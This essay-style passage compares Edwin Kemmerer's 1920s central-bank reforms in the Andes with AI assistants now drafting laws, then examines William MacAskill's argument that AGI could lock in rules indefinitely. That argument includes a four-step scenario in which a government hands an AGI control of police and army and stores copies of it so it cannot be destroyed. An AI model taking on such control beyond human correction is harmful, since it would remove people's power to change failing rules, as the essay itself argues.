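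Governments rewrote the limits on lending as well. Chile cut the minimum reserve from 50 to 35 percent and raised the limit on advances to the government from 20 to 80 percent of the bank's capital and reserves. Colombia and Ecuador made similar changes.

Kemmerer's advice may have delayed the break with gold. The countries without a central bank left gold first, although their reserves were still fairly high, and the countries that money doctors had advised left last. The delay probably hurt these economies, but how much is unclear. Between 1929 and 1932 output fell by 44 percent in Chile and 22 percent in Peru, yet it rose slightly in Colombia and Ecuador, which had similar rules. Countries that depended on mining exports suffered most.

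The banks survived, but with new purposes. By the 1960s they were helping to finance economic development, and by the 1990s their main task was to control inflation. Their boards changed just as much. Ecuador removed its union seat in 1930, after three years. Private bankers and business groups lost their seats in the other four countries by 1975, and in Ecuador in 1998.

This pattern fits the objection that institutions change gradually. Closing a central bank would have required finding another way to issue money and hold the country's reserves, while amending its charter took one law. The provisions that lasted were those governments could keep while changing their policies.

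*Kemmerer Lives!* goes further and attributes the similar evolution of the five boards over eighty years to Kemmerer's design. Worldwide trends explain much of this similarity equally well, because the Depression, the development policies of the 1960s and the later enthusiasm for independent central banks also affected countries he never visited. The division of responsibilities is better evidence of his influence. In countries that followed his model, a separate agency supervises commercial banks, while Argentina, Paraguay, Brazil and Uruguay gave that job to the central bank.

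### Would they have done the same without him?

The Andean countries would probably have founded central banks even without Kemmerer. International conferences in Brussels in 1920 and Genoa in 1922 had urged every country to have one, and 28 new ones opened worldwide between 1919 and 1939. Ecuador had begun to centralise its reserves before Kemmerer arrived.

But agreement on the goal had not been enough. Colombian politicians proposed 14 bills for such a bank between 1909 and 1919, and Chilean politicians proposed six between 1918 and 1924, but all of them failed. An outside expert with a complete draft gave the competing groups something to agree on, much as an announced date can help companies switch standards together. In Chile, a military government that had taken power in 1924 also pushed the reforms through without further debate in parliament.

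Other countries founded their central banks later, with Argentina's opening in 1935, Brazil's in 1964 and Uruguay's in 1967. Large state banks in those countries had resisted a new rival, so their delays don't show exactly what Colombia or Chile would have done without Kemmerer. Still, he probably influenced when the Andean banks opened, and their details, more than whether they opened at all.

A different adviser might not have changed the details much either. Otto Niemeyer of the Bank of England, who advised Brazil in 1931 and Argentina in 1933, disagreed with Kemmerer about whether governments should own shares in a central bank, but he too recommended a return to the gold-exchange standard. Argentina avoided following that advice because a local economist, Raúl Prebisch, wrote a rival plan for a bank that would counteract booms and slumps. Asking a second adviser won't expose an assumption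 that both advisers share, and the same would hold for AI assistants trained on similar data.

Advice from the United States later reversed. *Central bankers as good neighbours* (2009) describes missions in the 1940s, led mainly by Robert Triffin of the Federal Reserve, that rejected both the content and the style of Kemmerer's earlier missions. The banks that the earlier advice had helped to create were still there.

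### When an assistant drafts the rule

ChatGPT wrote an ordinance about stolen water meters that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed unanimously in 2023. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, told his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it only after the vote. The draft included a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a stolen meter, which he had not requested. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to help draft and revise its laws.

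These uses are too recent for anyone to have measured lasting effects. A law from 2023 has been open to repeal for only three years, and the Andean gold rules would also have looked durable after three years.

The effect also depends on whether assistants propose the same design to everyone. Researchers have found that coding agents are consistent in their choice of tools, which suggests that assistants might also propose similar rules, but a request for a by-law usually includes more detail about local circumstances than a request for a database does. Researchers could test this by asking several assistants to draft a charter for 50 imaginary towns of different sizes and politics, then counting which provisions recur. They would need to compare the results with charters that people wrote separately, since some provisions recur simply because they are sensible.

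An assistant could have a large effect by leaving a provision out of a draft. Suppose 1,000 towns write their first rules on police use of face recognition, and 30 percent of them would normally include an expiry date. If half the towns start from an assistant's draft that has no expiry date, and 80 percent of those leave the draft as it is, then 400 towns will have no expiry date. About 280 of them would not have included one anyway, so the assistant accounts for about 120. If the remaining 600 towns include one at the usual rate, the share of all towns with an expiry date falls from 30 to 18 percent.

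Expiry dates force people to look at a rule again. When the Colombian central bank's right to issue money was about to run out in the early 1950s, the government brought in foreign experts and the bank set up a commission to study reforms. The government then extended the right for 20 years and, against the experts' advice, gave business groups a larger role on the bank's board.

Whether one town's choice affects the next depends on the rule. If courts have settled what a widely used wording means, a new town has good reason to copy it, and an early lead for that wording can grow. How often one town's committee meets gives other towns no such reason to copy it. If most towns chose monthly meetings because an assistant suggested them, the pattern would reflect the advice alone, and any town could change its schedule without losing anything.

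*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's related concern that a handful of people at AI companies effectively decide how AIs behave, while millions of people already discuss political and ethical questions with those AIs every day. He also asks how an AI would act in rarer situations, such as a constitutional crisis. His argument is about the stakes and doesn't measure how much influence AI has had.

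### Could early rules last indefinitely?

MacAskill makes a much stronger claim about persistence in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that events in our lifetimes could shape civilisation for as long as it exists. He means effects that could easily have turned out differently, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and whose benefit or harm to that future we can predict.

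His argument starts from the reasons why rules and regimes have always changed. Leaders die, they can't fully control what their successors believe, and new technologies, rebellions and foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill thinks that AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could remove these causes one after another. His main example is a constitution that AI enforces:

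1. A dominant government trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. It gives the AGI control over the police and the army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still interpret the constitution in the same way.

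MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Other technologies could have similar effects. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design AI citizens who approve of the regime. Groups that settle distant star systems might hold them forever if attacking across such distances is much harder than defending.

These technologies needn't exist at the start. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would last about 1.3 million years. With a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, the government would have a 17 percent chance of lasting that long, and with a 99 percent chance, 84 percent. So the argument requires the yearly risk of losing power to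 roughly halve each time the period doubles.

The usual objection is that history has always been changing, so the effects of anything we do now will fade. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but not that history is about to settle. For that, he relies on his forecasts about technology, and he says he isn't confident that the events he describes will occur.

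The essay's historical examples are better evidence that rulers want to entrench their beliefs than that they can do so. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I banned it. MacAskill's best example of success is the US Constitution, which has preserved some of its framers' values for more than two centuries. But it is one of the most durable constitutions ever written, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical one lasts.

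The gold rules in Kemmerer's laws ended because the people who enforced them could see the damage and had the power to stop. If an AGI had enforced Chile's law of 1925 in the way MacAskill describes, the country would have stayed on gold however far its output fell. A government could avoid this by allowing amendments, but then the rules could drift as the central banks' purposes did. Whether early rules could last indefinitely therefore depends on whether people would give up the power to change them, or have it taken from them, and on whether anyone could build an AGI that reliably kept the same goal for centuries.

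MacAskill's third condition is also hard to meet. Someone who correctly predicted in 1923 that Colombia's central bank would last a century could not have deduced that it would be financing development in the 1960s and fighting inflation in the 1990s. An early choice may have permanent effects even if nobody can tell in advance whether they will be good. MacAskill would reply that some outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, are predictably bad.

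In his personal judgment, the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Most of the advice that assistants now give about by-laws and company policies has little to do with this fall, because the people who follow the advice can still change their rules.
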